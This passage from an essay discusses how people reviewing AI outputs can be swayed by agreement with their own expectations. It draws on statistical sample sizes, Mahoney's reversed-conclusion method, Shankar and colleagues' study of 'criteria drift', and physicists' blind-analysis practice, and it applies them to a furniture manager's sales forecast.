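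The test needs a lot of questions to detect a smaller effect. By the usual statistical standards, a dozen questions in each group would be enough to detect a 55-point effect of agreement, but telling 40% from 30% takes about 350 in each. On yes-or-no questions, a correct output can disagree with the reviewer only when the reviewer is wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time would have to answer about 1,750 questions to supply 350 such cases. A company would therefore have to pool many reviewers' results. The pooled results could show that a department barely checks its AI outputs, but not whether a particular manager checks them.

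Many questions also have no known answer. The company could use old forecasts whose outcomes it now knows, though a recent model may have learned those outcomes in training. It could also use Mahoney's method, giving some reviewers an analysis and others the same analysis with its conclusion reversed, then comparing how often those who expect a recovery accept each version. This measures how much agreeing with the conclusion affects acceptance, even when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't show whether reviewers recognise a correct output.

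### Standards that improve once people see outputs

The strongest argument against fixing a standard early is that people often don't know what they want until they see some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals who build software with language models as they used a tool for writing automatic checks. Most worked on a set task in which a model picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

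Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

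Holding people to their first standard can do harm. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. But a reviewer might also excuse a favourite output by relaxing "every" to "most" on the grounds that the model often fails. The study had no independent measure of whether the new criteria were better, so it can't show whether participants learned what to look for or just lowered their standards.

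As a compromise, physicists may use some early data to design an analysis, as long as they leave those data out of the final result. A reviewer could read outputs on similar questions, revise the criteria freely, and then settle them before seeing the output under review. The manager could practise on forecasts for desks before judging the one for chairs. One of Shankar's participants suggested that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

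Recording a judgment first carries a different risk, because a firm commitment can strengthen confirmation bias. Writing down a standard should be safer than writing down a prediction, because a manager who has written "growth of at least 3% counts as a recovery" has no prediction to defend if sales stay flat. If the board also wants a prediction, the manager could give it as a probability and keep it sealed until the review is over.

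People who follow a fixed plan can also miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare particle decay and concentrated on removing background noise, because an earlier experiment had suggested that any signal would be below a very low limit. Another laboratory then found a signal about a hundred times stronger than that limit, and the physicist realised that the team could have seen it on the first day. A manager who checks a forecast only against criteria written in advance might overlook a warning that the company's largest customer is about to close.

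Another obstacle, according to MacCoun and Perlmutter, is that researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the results they want. The furniture manager has even less incentive, having already told the board to expect a recovery. The board would have to require the safeguards itself, starting with a rule that it always receives the first forecast unedited.
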